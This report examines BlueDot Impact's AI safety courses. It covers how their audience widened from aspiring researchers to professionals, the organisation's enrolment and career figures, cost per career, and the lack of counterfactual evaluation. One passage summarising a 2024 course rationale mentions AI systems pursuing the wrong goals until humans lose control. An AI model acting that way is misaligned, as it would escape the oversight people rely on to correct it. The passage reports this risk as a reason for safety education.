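# Broadening AI safety courses from aspiring researchers to general professionals: the case of BlueDot Impact

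## BlueDot Impact and how its audience changed, 2021 to 2026

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence through technical research, policy and security. It also teaches AI governance (the laws, standards, company rules and treaties that steer how people build and use AI) and biosecurity, which deals with pandemics and biological attacks. BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. By late 2026 it had 20 staff and a headquarters in San Francisco, and more than 10,000 people had taken its courses, according to its *About us* page. It is unrelated to the Canadian company BlueDot, which tracks infectious diseases.

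The early courses were for people who might become researchers in alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. BlueDot now also addresses lawyers, diplomats, company founders, biologists and people who have only read about AI in the news.

Courses like these are a form of field-building, work that increases the number, skill or organisation of people in a field rather than doing the field's research. Much field-building in AI safety has served a research pipeline, the sequence of courses, fellowships and jobs that turns newcomers into researchers. For example, someone might take an introductory course, win a place on a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and then join a safety team at an AI company or a government institute.

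A course at the start of such a pipeline is a recruitment course, which succeeds when participants move into work in the field. A general education course succeeds when participants understand the subject and use it in the jobs they already have, whether in a courtroom, a newsroom or a ministry. A recruiter has reason to select applicants strictly and give the most promising few more staff time, while a general educator has to attend to the average participant. If 50 people in a class of 1,000 change careers, that may be excellent recruitment, but it isn't evidence of what the other 950 learned.

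### From Cambridge to San Francisco

BlueDot Impact says on the jobs site Impactpool that it began with a handful of people at Cambridge who wanted to work on AI safety but could not find where to start. The main arguments were scattered across the internet, and there were no courses and few people to talk to. They started reading groups, which became courses, including AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary.

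BlueDot Impact was founded in August 2022. In its founding announcement, it said its purpose was to increase the number of people working on some of the world's most pressing problems. Its founders believed that many capable people were already interested and wanted help to take "the career-switching leap". They had already run rounds of the AI safety course and a sister course on alternative proteins, although BlueDot's timeline now dates its first AI safety course to 2022, with 400 participants.

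BlueDot Impact ran its alignment course of February to April 2023 as eight weeks of reading and online discussion, at about four hours a week, followed by a four-week project. This was a cohort course, which people take on a fixed schedule in small groups that meet live with a facilitator. People take a self-paced course alone, at any time, without an admissions process or live sessions.

BlueDot Impact widened its range of subjects during 2023. That summer it renamed its course website from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals. It also designed a new governance course and tried out a course on pandemics with 100 professionals from medicine, public health and synthetic biology. In its review of that year, BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups were teaching from its curricula without its involvement, and said it was providing training materials for UK policymakers.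 In *Jamie Bernardi*, Bernardi (2023) explained in his old Cambridge college's magazine why he had co-founded BlueDot. The magazine introduced him as helping to educate machine learning engineers, policymakers and students.

BlueDot moved to London that year and grew quickly in the next. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model whose results in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even specialists. BlueDot decided that its courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming, interviewed more than 50 experts, and in 2025 published a plan for a new set of courses. The plan is based on defence in depth, the practice in nuclear and aviation engineering of using several independent safeguards because any one can fail. BlueDot sorted AI safety work into five layers: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining the systems that have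 them, hardening society against attacks, and helping society adapt to AGI.

BlueDot listed occupations for each layer: treaty negotiators and chip security experts for prevention, crisis responders for hardening society, and economists and philosophers for adaptation. It concluded that the field needed "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers", and it widened its audience mainly to recruit that workforce. The plan treated economists as people to train for adaptation, and BlueDot expected its specialists to place the people they trained in jobs.

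BlueDot began running monthly courses in 2025, a year later than planned in the 2023 review. That year it also announced an expansion to San Francisco, and in 2026 it moved its headquarters there. It intends to grow from 20 staff to 50 within twelve months.

### Who may enter

A course can become broader in entry (who may take it), scale (how many people take it) or purpose (what it trains them for). These can change independently. An organiser can drop every entry requirement and still run the course to find the ten people in a thousand who will switch careers, and a seminar for twenty judges can be purely general education.

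BlueDot Impact's courses have opened to a wider audience. In November 2026 it listed four free cohort courses. Each takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Participants read and write for a few hours per unit, then join a two-hour video discussion with a facilitator, usually in groups of about eight. Most people start with AGI Strategy and specialise afterwards.

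The 25-hour AGI Strategy course has the loosest requirements of the four. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes its audience as experts in policy, security, operations or engineering who want to redirect their skills, people heading for technical or governance jobs, and newcomers "serious about making big moves". Recent classes have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers. BlueDot tells applicants that it does not care about their CVs, but that the course is for people "new to working on AI safety, not new to thinking hard".

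BlueDot Impact's 30-hour Technical AI Safety course has stayed closest to the original audience. It is for researchers, engineers, and people at or just out of top universities. Applicants need a basic understanding of how language model training works, and BlueDot sends those who lack it to AI Foundations, a two-hour self-paced primer.

The governance course has become longer and open to more people. In a summary of its courses that was online in July 2026, BlueDot Impact described 25 hours of study and recommended taking AGI Strategy first. By November the course took 40 hours and required no previous course. BlueDot invites applications to *Frontier AI Governance* from technical people curious about policy, professionals in fields such as law, national security, economics, diplomacy and journalism, and anyone considering their next step. "Frontier" refers to the most capable AI systems,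 and BlueDot warns applicants that the course does not teach corporate compliance.

Of BlueDot Impact's four courses, *Biosecurity* names the most types of people it is meant for. The 30-hour course is for computer scientists, entrepreneurs, scientists, policy professionals and "high-potential people, any field", and it assumes no knowledge of biology. People still have to apply to all four courses. BlueDot encourages those who do not fit the descriptions to apply anyway, but the course pages don't give an admission rate, so an outsider cannot tell how selective the courses still are.

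BlueDot Impact's courses and programmes become more selective as the time commitment grows. *The Future of AI*, a free, self-paced introduction of about 90 minutes, is the only course on the main list that anyone can take without applying. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists full-time programmes that people attend in person. The Deep Field Fellowship lasts eight weeks in San Francisco, with flights, housing and food paid, and is for people who have already decided to work on making AI go well. Incubator Week gives prospective co-founders five days to test working together, and an AI Security Bootcamp trains technical people in practical security. BlueDot also makes grants for projects, career changes, journalism and new organisations.

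### How many people

The number of people BlueDot trains has also grown, though its own figures are not quite consistent. Its timeline lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The total of 4,800 is close to the "~5,000" in its 2025 plan. But its 2023 review counted more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022, while the timeline has only 1,300 people for those two years across all subjects. The discrepancy is larger than it looks, because some participants drop out before graduating. BlueDot published no breakdown with these figures that would explain it.

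In March 2026, BlueDot Impact reported more than 6,000 alumni on its homepage, which invited visitors to help with the transition to transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did). The Impactpool text gave over 7,000 in April, and the current figure, as of November, is over 10,000. The July summary of courses gives only "over 5,000", but it also places the headquarters in London and puts total funding at half the present amount, so the text was probably old. If the other numbers were up to date when BlueDot posted them, it gained about 3,000 alumni between April and November, nearly as many as in the whole of 2024.

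It is harder to establish whom the 10,000 includes. On *About us*, BlueDot attaches the number to its cohort courses, which would leave out people who took only the 90-minute introduction, The Future of AI. Yet BlueDot repeats the number on the introduction's page, as people it has "trained", and gives a certificate to those who finish. It does not state on any of its course pages whether people who completed only the introduction count towards the total. This matters because 90 minutes alone at a screen is much less training than 25 hours of reading and discussion. Adding up the yearly figures could also count some people twice, because BlueDot encourages people to take more than one course and does not explain whether it counts them once or each time.

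### What the courses train people for

BlueDot's purpose has changed much less than its admissions or scale. It sounded most like a provider of general education in its review of 2023, where it wrote of "a world where decision-makers are equipped" to make powerful technologies benefit everyone. Even then, its priority for 2024 was to help its top students find opportunities after graduating, and it worked with recruiters at partner organisations to find candidates among its alumni. It kept courses part-time because it expected the most ambitious people to already have demanding jobs.

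BlueDot Impact stated its aim more clearly in 2026. *About this blog* describes its mission as finding people who could help and supporting them "to work full-time on the most important problems". On Impactpool, BlueDot writes, "Our goal isn't just to educate people". It tells applicants to the technical course that it "runs a talent pipeline, not just a course", and that staff look out for promising participants during the course and introduce them to hiring managers.

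BlueDot also measures its success by the jobs its graduates get. Its homepage advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, and according to its 2025 plan, about 1,000 of some 5,000 people were in high-impact jobs. Neither number comes with a definition of an impactful job, and neither shows how many of these people would have found such jobs without the course. Someone who applies for a course on technical AI safety may well have been looking for a job in the field already.

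BlueDot Impact has good reason to admit teachers and lawyers, and to teach thousands of people at a time, even if it still aims to recruit people into AI safety, because it wants the field's workforce to grow fiftyfold. In a post about helping people start new organisations, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and argued that the number should reach 100,000 by 2030. In October 2026, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in a podcast published by BlueDot that two to three thousand people were working to make AI go well. Even if all 10,000 alumni had taken full-time jobs in the field, they would make up only a tenth of the target.

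The governance course is a partial exception. It invites professionals to bring better judgement about AI to the work they already do, which is general education, though it also points other participants towards fellowships and new careers. *The Future of AI* is a clearer example of general education, since a person can finish it in an evening and go back to an unrelated job. For much of 2026, BlueDot introduced it as a way to learn what AI can do and "how you can start contributing to a better future". By 2 December, it opened with "For anyone new to AI".

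## The 2022 alignment course, built to recruit researchers

Before they founded BlueDot Impact, Dewi Erwan and Jamie Bernardi worked for Cambridge Effective Altruism, a local group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. From January to March 2022 the group ran AGI Safety Fundamentals online, with one track on alignment and another on governance. Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind who had moved to OpenAI, designed the alignment track. BlueDot Impact later listed the track's objectives as teaching participants about alignment, motivating them to work on it, and helping them find opportunities to do so. Only the first would belong in a general education course, since the other two concern participants' careers.

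### Who the course was for and how it worked

Ngo (2021), in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, expected the course to be most useful to people with a background in mathematics, computer science or machine learning. But anyone could apply, and an optional opening week introduced machine learning to those who had never studied it. The organisers put participants with similar knowledge into groups of four to six. Each group met online for an hour and a half a week to discuss readings and exercises they had done beforehand.

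A facilitator led each meeting. Cambridge Effective Altruism (2021), in *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals*, asked for people who already knew at least half of the material and could spare about four hours a week, and paid them £800 for the eight weeks. After the weekly discussions, participants spent several weeks on a project of their choice and presented it at a final session. Ngo wanted the project to go beyond discussing other people's ideas and be "a tangible step towards contributing to the field". Cambridge Effective Altruism told prospective facilitators that the projects would help graduates do good research later, that the course would pass on news of jobs, and that by teaching they would contribute to "the creation of future researchers and policymakers".

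This format suits recruitment. In a small group, a newcomer gets to know a few people considering the same move and a facilitator who already knows the field. The project gives them something to show an employer. Many participants seem to have wanted this help. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that the vast majority of the 61 respondents to a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. The organisers had announced the survey on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, so the respondents were probably keener than the average participant.

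BlueDot sought the same audience when it ran the alignment course again in February 2023. It most wanted people well placed to do technical alignment research, such as software engineers and students of technical subjects. But it considered all applicants, and expected 25 to 50% of the class to come from other backgrounds, including organisers of local groups.

### The 2024 career analysis

Two years after its 2022 course, BlueDot Impact followed up on the people from the alignment track and posted the results on LessWrong as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). The organisers had received 450 applications and offered 342 people a place, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety when they were accepted. By 2024 it counted 123 who were doing so more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

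For the start of the course, BlueDot relied on the application forms, in which people had given a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience in AI safety and their career plans. For 2024, it looked up each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of "AI safety-motivated work". It also surveyed alumni in January 2024, but did not publish how many replied or which jobs it had counted. A researcher on an AI company's alignment team is easy to classify, but an engineer who makes the same company's products more reliable is harder, because the answer depends on the engineer's motives. BlueDot was judging those motives for its own graduates.

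BlueDot reported the 123 as "37% of 342", but 123 is 36% of 342. It may have divided by a number between 329 and 336, which would fit if a few people had turned down their places, though it mentions no denominator other than 342. It could also have made a slip, since 125 people would be 37% of 342. Its timeline lists 400 participants for 2022, more than the 342 people it says it offered places. The governance track might account for the difference, but BlueDot doesn't explain it.

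A larger uncertainty is how many of the 342 actually took the course. BlueDot admits that in 2022 the organisers had "no idea" whether people did the readings or who attended each session. Some facilitators reported attendance on a form, but most of the time they ignored it. A person who accepted a place and never turned up therefore counts the same as one who came every week. Without reliable attendance records, nobody can now check whether the people who attended most entered the field more often than similar people who dropped out early, as they should have if the course was changing careers.

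BlueDot then grouped the 105 additional people by what they had written in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they either planned to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot compared their applications with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and judged that most of the 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course. In its conclusion, BlueDot dropped the word "most" and gave the number as 20.

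The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. Based on their survey answers, BlueDot claims that the course helped them find suitable jobs sooner and do better in them, but not that it changed their direction.

The total of 105 newcomers may also be too low. BlueDot got it by subtracting 18 from 123, which assumes that all 18 people who were in the field at the start were still there two years later. If some of them had left, more than 105 people would have joined.

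### What the course cost per career

BlueDot did not publish a cost per career, but its figures allow a rough calculation. At £440 each, 342 places cost about £150,000. The table divides that total by different counts of people. The £440 is BlueDot's own figure, and the other costs are calculated from it.

| People counted | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a place | 342 | £440 |
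| Working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | about £1,220 |
| Additional people since the start of the course | 105 | about £1,430 |
| People the course redirected, by BlueDot's estimate | 20 | about £7,500 |
| People the course redirected, if "most of the 20" means 11 | 11 | about £13,700 |

Even £13,700 is well below a year's salary for a researcher, so the course looks cheap if it did redirect 11 people. The £440 may not cover every cost, though. If every group of four to six had its own facilitator at £800, facilitators alone cost £133 to £200 per participant. Two staff members also spent two weeks on applications, and one worked full-time for three months on logistics. BlueDot doesn't say whether the £440 includes their pay.

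The calculation also leaves out whatever came between the course and the job. Someone who took the course, then did a fellowship such as MATS, and then joined a safety team counts in full towards BlueDot's 105, and the fellowship can count the same person in full too. Adding up the results of several such programmes would therefore make the cost of a new researcher look lower than it is.

For the 85 people who already had plans, the course's value depends on how much sooner they started work, which BlueDot didn't estimate. If the course led each of them to start six months sooner, the field gained about 42 years of work at roughly £3,500 a year, even with the whole cost of the course charged to these 85 people. If they started one month sooner, it gained about seven years at more than £21,000 a year. Both are plausible prices for skilled work.

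### What would have happened without the course

These figures all depend on the course's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. BlueDot had no comparison group, so the data don't show how much of the rise from 5% to 37% the course caused, but at least some of it would have happened anyway.

People who already work on AI safety have little need for an introduction to it, so almost any introductory course will start with a low percentage of participants working in the field. People who volunteer to spend two months of evenings studying AGI are also much more likely than others to end up working on it. Many participants were probably at an age when people find their first proper job, since the median age of those who filled in the feedback form for the summer 2021 round was 24. Bernardi acknowledged in 2024 that people take a course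 because they are already interested in its subject, so "you'll never know the counterfactual" (quoted in Thomas-Walters 2026, *Do AI safety talent programmes work*).

Many of BlueDot's participants also had other routes into the field. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that 60% of the people accepted for a later round of the alignment course had applied on someone's recommendation. About 20% had heard of it through the effective altruism community, and 15% through 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI safety. Someone advised by 80,000 Hours might well apply for a job in the field without taking a course first. An effective altruism group ran the 2022 course, so its participants probably had at least as many of these connections.

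The field was also growing quickly, from roughly 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, by an approximate count of staff at organisations that work on AI safety. METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour, started in 2023, as did the UK government's AI Safety Institute. Participants who had no realistic job to apply for in January 2022 could choose between several by 2024. BlueDot noted that graduates now had "far more opportunities", and took this as a reason to expect more from its later courses. The growth in jobs is equally a reason to expect that the 2022 participants would have found work without the course.

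The growth of the field makes the number 105 hard to interpret. It equals about 15% of the increase in workers between 2022 and 2025, which is a lot for one round of a part-time course. The course could have brought that many people into the field. It could also have attracted people who were already heading there, in which case the percentage would be high even if the teaching made no difference.

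BlueDot's division of the 105 into 20 and 85 is its best evidence, because it rests partly on what people wrote before the course, when nobody knew how their careers would turn out. But the number of people whose careers the course changed could still be lower or higher than 20. The 20 include people who had no career plans, and a person without plans who applies to study AGI might have drifted into AI safety anyway. Applicants also had a reason to sound committed, because they wanted a place. Some of the 85 may have been less determined than their applications suggested, and without the course some would have given up a tentative plan.

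In an earlier survey, after the summer 2021 round, participants said on average that they had become 10% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety. If they meant ten percentage points, and the 2022 course had the same effect, it would have added about 34 people to the field, which is much closer to 20 than to 105. This is a rough guess based on self-reports, and only 83 of 168 participants filled in the form.

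Readers on LessWrong objected to how BlueDot presented its results in a post whose original title described the participants as "having an impact". One reader replied that the numbers measured at most how many people regarded themselves as working on AI safety, and that someone could do a lot of good in another job. The reader liked the course but thought the post read too much like marketing to trust. BlueDot thanked the reader and changed the title to "working on AI safety". The new wording was more accurate, but it didn't settle how much good the 123 participants were doing in their jobs.

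BlueDot expected its newer courses to do even more good, mainly because its teaching had improved. In 2022 participants worked through a fixed list of resources and discussed a few open-ended questions, sometimes with facilitators the organisers had found at the last minute. By 2024 BlueDot was tracking attendance, disbanding poorly attended groups, and employing trained facilitators who each taught five to ten courses. Better teaching should help people learn, but it would raise the career figures much less if those figures mainly reflected who applied.

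Thomas-Walters points out that even when the course did change someone's career, the placement adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found somebody equally good. BlueDot's analysis covers only its own participants, so finding out would require asking the employers. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's post replied that a programme can still save employers time by picking out good candidates, even when it adds nobody to the field.

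### Comparing participants with rejected applicants

Comparing participants with rejected applicants would address part of the problem, because the rejected applicants were also interested enough to apply and experienced the same growth in jobs. If many of them also went to work on AI safety, the course deserves less credit for the participants who did.

Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety, looked at 17 programmes that train people for the field, including BlueDot, MATS and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group, and only two had published the response rate of the survey behind their results. The methods behind the 2024 analysis are nevertheless more fully disclosed than those behind BlueDot's later claim that 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months.

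Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off score. If a programme admits everyone who scores above 70 out of 100, applicants who score 71 and those who score 69 are probably very similar, but only the first group takes the course. If the people just above the line are much more likely to be working on AI safety 18 months later, the course is the most likely reason. The researcher can look up careers on LinkedIn instead of running a survey, and can use scores the programme already holds. Past applicants would need to consent to this new use of their data, unless the programme could document another legal basis for it.

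The method works best where scores are a weak guide to ability near the cut-off, and Jones's data suggest that BlueDot's scores had limited predictive power. In the March 2024 round, 14% of the participants whom BlueDot had rated "strong yes" produced a high-quality project, against 12% of the others. The "strong yes" group was no more likely to attend regularly, but facilitators recommended more of them (11% against 5%). Jones compared only people who had been admitted, so his figures can't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

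Jones also checked what a few rejected applicants were doing a few months later. Some were trying seriously to get into AI safety, and some had succeeded. He concluded that BlueDot had probably been wrong to reject them. Their progress is also evidence against the course causing career changes, because they were entering the field without it. Jones didn't say how many applicants he had checked, so the observation proves little by itself, but it shows that BlueDot could have done the comparison with publicly available information online.

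Comparing participants with rejected applicants would have been less precise for the 2022 course than Thomas-Walters assumes. Thomas-Walters writes that all 17 programmes reject a large majority of their applicants, but in 2022 Cambridge Effective Altruism offered places to 76% of applicants and turned away only 108. About a third of the participants who were not already in the field entered it within two years. With groups of these sizes, the difference between participants and rejected applicants would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. If the course was responsible for all 105 additional people, the gap would be about 32 points, which is large enough to detect. BlueDot's own estimate of 20 people amounts to a gap of about six points, which would be too small to confirm.

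Rejected applicants could read the curriculum on their own, since Ngo had published it, or apply again for the next round, and either would make the course look less effective than it was. If the organisers had chosen well, the rejected applicants would have been weaker candidates to begin with, which would make the course look more effective than it was. Comparing only the applicants nearest the cut-off would reduce the second problem but leave even fewer people to compare.

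Some people who run or study such programmes doubt that evaluations should focus on applicants near the cut-off. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, wrote that the camps exist mostly for the three best participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve together and whom a study of borderline applicants would miss. Another commenter had raised a similar worry, and Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to have found their way into the field alone, so a course may make the most difference to people who only just got in. Neither side had data to settle the question. It matters for BlueDot because a course meant to find a few exceptional people needs different evidence from one meant to help the average participant.

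A third commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they were doing now. Paying all 108 people the organisers rejected in 2022 would have cost $5,400, a few per cent of what the organisers spent on the course. Later rounds would give a much more precise answer, because BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024 alone and by then was recording a score for every applicant.

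## The 2023-2024 plan to train policymakers and industry leaders

According to BlueDot Impact's *Blog*, Dewi Erwan posted the career figures for the 2022 course on 20 May 2024 and an appeal to donors for $5 million, *Case for Support: 2024-2026*, on 10 June. In the appeal, BlueDot cited the figures, which were about people who had moved into AI safety work, but proposed to use the money to train "thousands of the world's most influential decision-makers" within two years. It also told donors that 123 alumni of the 2022 course held "impactful" AI safety roles, which is close to the wording LessWrong readers had objected to.

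### The argument to donors

BlueDot based its plan on the claim that nobody has both the ability and the incentive to steer technologies as powerful as AI and synthetic biology. Governments struggle to attract capable people because of low salaries and poor working conditions, and they train their staff badly or not at all. Technology companies attract capable people but compete for market share, which gives them reason to hurry and cut corners. BlueDot planned to give decision-makers in both government and industry the understanding and motivation to make the technologies benefit everyone.

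Training suits governments better than companies. A free course can give officials training they lack, though it does nothing about their pay. BlueDot described the problem at AI companies as competition, which remains even when managers understand the risks. Training helps there only if the people who take it change how the company behaves. BlueDot's best example was that some alumni had helped develop Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policies, the company's rules on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. BlueDot did not say how many alumni this was, or whether they would have done the same work without the course.

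Six months later BlueDot gave its participants a different reason for the courses. In *Why we run our AI safety courses*, Jones (2024) wrote that transformative AI, which he defined as AI that speeds up innovation about tenfold, was a realistic possibility within ten years. He warned that people could misuse such systems, or that the systems could make grave mistakes while acting on their own or pursue the wrong goals until humans lost control. He defined a catastrophe as an event that kills about a billion people, and reasoned that even a 1% chance of one amounts to 10 million expected deaths. He also cited surveys of authors at two leading machine learning conferences, in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%.

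Jones argued that very few people have the skills, context and motivation to reduce these risks, and BlueDot believed its participants could join them. He did not single out officials or executives. He left present-day harms such as scams and discriminatory decisions to other courses, because more people already work on them and society can usually recover from them.

Both accounts can be true, but the argument to donors is a case for general education, and Jones's is a case for recruitment. If a civil servant left a ministry for a safety team at an AI company, that would be a recruitment success, but it would worsen the shortage of talent in government that BlueDot had described.

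Jones's arithmetic doesn't help BlueDot choose between teaching ministers and teaching engineers. He calculated that removing the risk altogether would avoid ten million expected deaths, but he did not estimate how much of the risk a course removes. A class that removed only a millionth of it would still avoid ten expected deaths, so almost any course looks worthwhile, whichever group attends.

### The targets

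BlueDot Impact asked for one donation of more than $2 million to expand its operations, two or three of $0.7 million to $1 million to each pay for a course for a year, and three to five of $200,000 to $400,000 to each pay for a single round with 400 students, or $500 to $1,000 per student. The table compares the plan's other numbers with what BlueDot later reported. The figures for 2025 students and new courses are estimates.

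| Target set in June 2024 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 students in 2024, up from 800 in 2023 | 3,500 | Met |
| About 5,000 students in 2025 | 1,200 to 2,200 | Missed |
| Cost per student down from £1,200 to £550 | No figure on the later course pages | Unknown |
| Five to ten new courses in 2025 | Two or three new subjects | Probably missed |

The 3,500 comes from BlueDot's timeline, which adds up to 4,800 people by the end of 2024. In December 2025, BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance* still advertised "6,000+ alumni". If that number was current and meant fewer than 7,000, BlueDot trained between 1,200 and 2,200 people in 2025, less than half of what it had planned.

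The plan implied that BlueDot Impact would have trained about 9,200 people in total by the end of 2025. By June 2026 it claimed more than 10,000, which would mean it reached the planned total about half a year late. But it had reported 7,000 only two months earlier and is very unlikely to have trained 3,000 people in that time, so the two figures may not cover the same people.

BlueDot spent £1,200 per student in 2023, nearly three times the £440 it reported for 2022, though the two figures may not cover the same costs. Reducing this to £550 depended on enrolling many students, because BlueDot planned to employ more Teaching Fellows as full-time facilitators, whose salaries would not fall if enrolment did. With so few students in 2025, it probably spent more on each than it had hoped. Even at £550 each, the 8,000 students planned for 2024 and 2025 would have cost £4.4 million (about $5.7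 million), so BlueDot would have needed income beyond the $5 million.

Open Philanthropy (2024), a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, soon recommended a grant to BlueDot of nearly that sum, about $4.98 million over two years. But Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, a copy of the grant record, lists the grant at $2.47 million after a change in February 2025. The smaller grant may help explain the shortfall in students, as may BlueDot's decision, after OpenAI announced o3, to rebuild its courses rather than run the old ones more often.

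That decision also changed which courses BlueDot Impact created. In June 2024 its tentative ideas were cybersecurity for AI companies, technical AI governance, particular biosecurity proposals, and policy for pandemic preparedness. None of these is among the four cohort courses it listed in November 2026. It launched The Future of AI in 2025 and then AGI Strategy, and its course for economists brings the number of new subjects to three. The total reaches five only if the rebuilt governance and technical courses count as new. BlueDot Impact also closed a five-day version of the governance course, whose last round began on 24 February 2025, according to its *AI Governance Fast-Track*.

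### Recruitment inside the plan

BlueDot Impact kept looking for future staff for the field while it raised money to teach decision-makers. It told donors that it introduced the best students to experts after each course. It also shared student data with Anthropic, Constellation (a centre for AI safety researchers) and GovAI (an AI governance research organisation) to help them find candidates for vacancies. BlueDot did not say which data it shared or what students had agreed to.

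BlueDot intended to collect more information about participants. The organisers of the student groups that taught from its curricula, including some at Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, spent hundreds of hours on administration. BlueDot proposed to give these groups its course platform in 2025, which would save the organisers time and show BlueDot who was taking part at each university. It planned to pass this information on to partner organisations as well, so a student who joined a campus reading group could have ended up on a list of potential recruits.

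Sharing data with employers is also a problem for officials. A civil servant who drafts rules for AI companies may not want the course that taught her about those companies' risks to give one of them her details. BlueDot could reply that staff who care about safety improve the companies they join, but a donor who gave money to strengthen governments was still also paying to help Anthropic hire.

The courses still addressed people who wanted to change jobs. In a post on advertising, BlueDot Impact described its June 2024 alignment course as a way into technical AI safety research. The typical participant had several years' work experience and a background in computer science, machine learning or software engineering, and often lived in the United States or Britain. As late as December 2025, the governance page described its policy audience as professionals "transitioning into AI governance"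 from government, think tanks or law. The November 2026 version of the page invites readers to bring better judgement to their existing work.

### How many officials and executives took part

BlueDot gave donors no count of officials or executives. It wrote that it had trained 2,000 people from 120 countries, including government policymakers, startup chief executives, journalists, and technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only some of these people are decision-makers in the ordinary sense. Besides the alumni who worked on Anthropic's policies, it mentioned specialists who tested AI models at the UK's AI Safety Institute or studied the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind. It gave no example of a senior official or executive who made a different decision after taking a course.

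The employers BlueDot advertises are not much help either. In December 2025 the governance page named 12 organisations where alumni worked, four of them public bodies: the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), the United Nations, NATO and the OECD. By November 2026 BlueDot named 25, and still only four were public bodies, with the European Commission in place of the OECD. Most of the additions work on AI safety or fund it. These lists are advertising, so the proportions don't reflect the alumni as a whole, and NATO could be listed because of one junior employee. But they show which employers BlueDot expected to impress applicants.

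BlueDot Impact tried to reach people in politics by advertising its August 2024 governance course in Politico, a politics and policy news outlet, for the first time, as well as on LinkedIn and Twitter. The course received more than 1,100 applications, and about 15% of the people accepted had come through paid advertising. The Politico campaign did surprisingly badly. BlueDot blamed the ads' small text and cluttered layout, and had some evidence for this: the larger versions were clicked at five times the rate of the small ones and beat Politico's own benchmark. Politico's readers may have been willing to look at a course on AI governance, but BlueDot did not report how many of them applied.

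Of BlueDot's LinkedIn advertisements, one that promised a certificate attracted people most cheaply, but BlueDot accepted few of them. Recruiters may see an interest in certificates as a sign of a weak applicant, but it is an ordinary reason for civil servants to take a course. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), a study of training for public servants in Brazil's Federal District, describes official certification as an advantage of teaching through the government's own school. The Learning Hub of Britain's National Health Service, a public training catalogue, lists BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025), but the entry had no user ratings.

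Organisers who admit people by occupation can count them more easily. Imperial Policy Forum's *Empowering civil service leaders to harness AI’s potential* announces a nine-month fellowship for twenty senior British civil servants, each with an academic mentor and a research project. GovAI runs a 12-week part-time programme for policy professionals in the US government and think tanks, though it too aims to "accelerate or launch careers".

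In 2024, BlueDot mostly measured whether people finished its courses. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 50% of participants completed a project, up from 36% in March, and that 67% attended the eighth session, down from 71%. He thought an extra week in the timetable might explain the drop in attendance. These figures can help improve the teaching, but they don't show whether policymakers did anything differently at work.

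BlueDot Impact's claim to equip decision-makers rests on testimonials and a few examples of where alumni work. In its review of 2023, it quoted a former student on now being able to "hold my own in AI governance conversations" with experts. Others had found a collaborator or made useful contacts. BlueDot didn't say what jobs these former students had. The evidence is weaker than what it had for the careers of its alignment students.

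### Training officials elsewhere

The closest test of whether such training can change decisions comes from Pakistan. *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021) sets out a registered plan to randomly assign 300 deputy ministers to three groups of 100. One group would attend a workshop on the benefits of AI for policymaking, another would attend a workshop on its harms, and the third would get no training. The workshops would run over two days that November. Afterwards, the researchers would ask the officials how important they thought AI was for policy and check government records for their actual decisions.

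Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) found in *AI Education as State Capacity* that the training workshops affected officials' willingness to adopt AI and their decisions, including how much money they allocated to digitisation. Some officials were also randomly assigned to activism about fairness in AI, which reduced both. Citizens on an online platform rated the trained officials' effort more highly, especially in land disputes, but the fairness activism lowered those ratings. The registered plan had three separate groups and did not combine messages in this way, so the fairness result deserves more caution.

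This supports BlueDot's belief that training can reach people with power and affect what they do. It is also a reason for unease, because the officials followed the material they were given, moving towards spending after the workshops and away from it after the activism. This does not show that they had become better judges of AI. A course on catastrophic risk might make officials more cautious in the same way, and whether that was an improvement would depend on how accurately the course described the risk.

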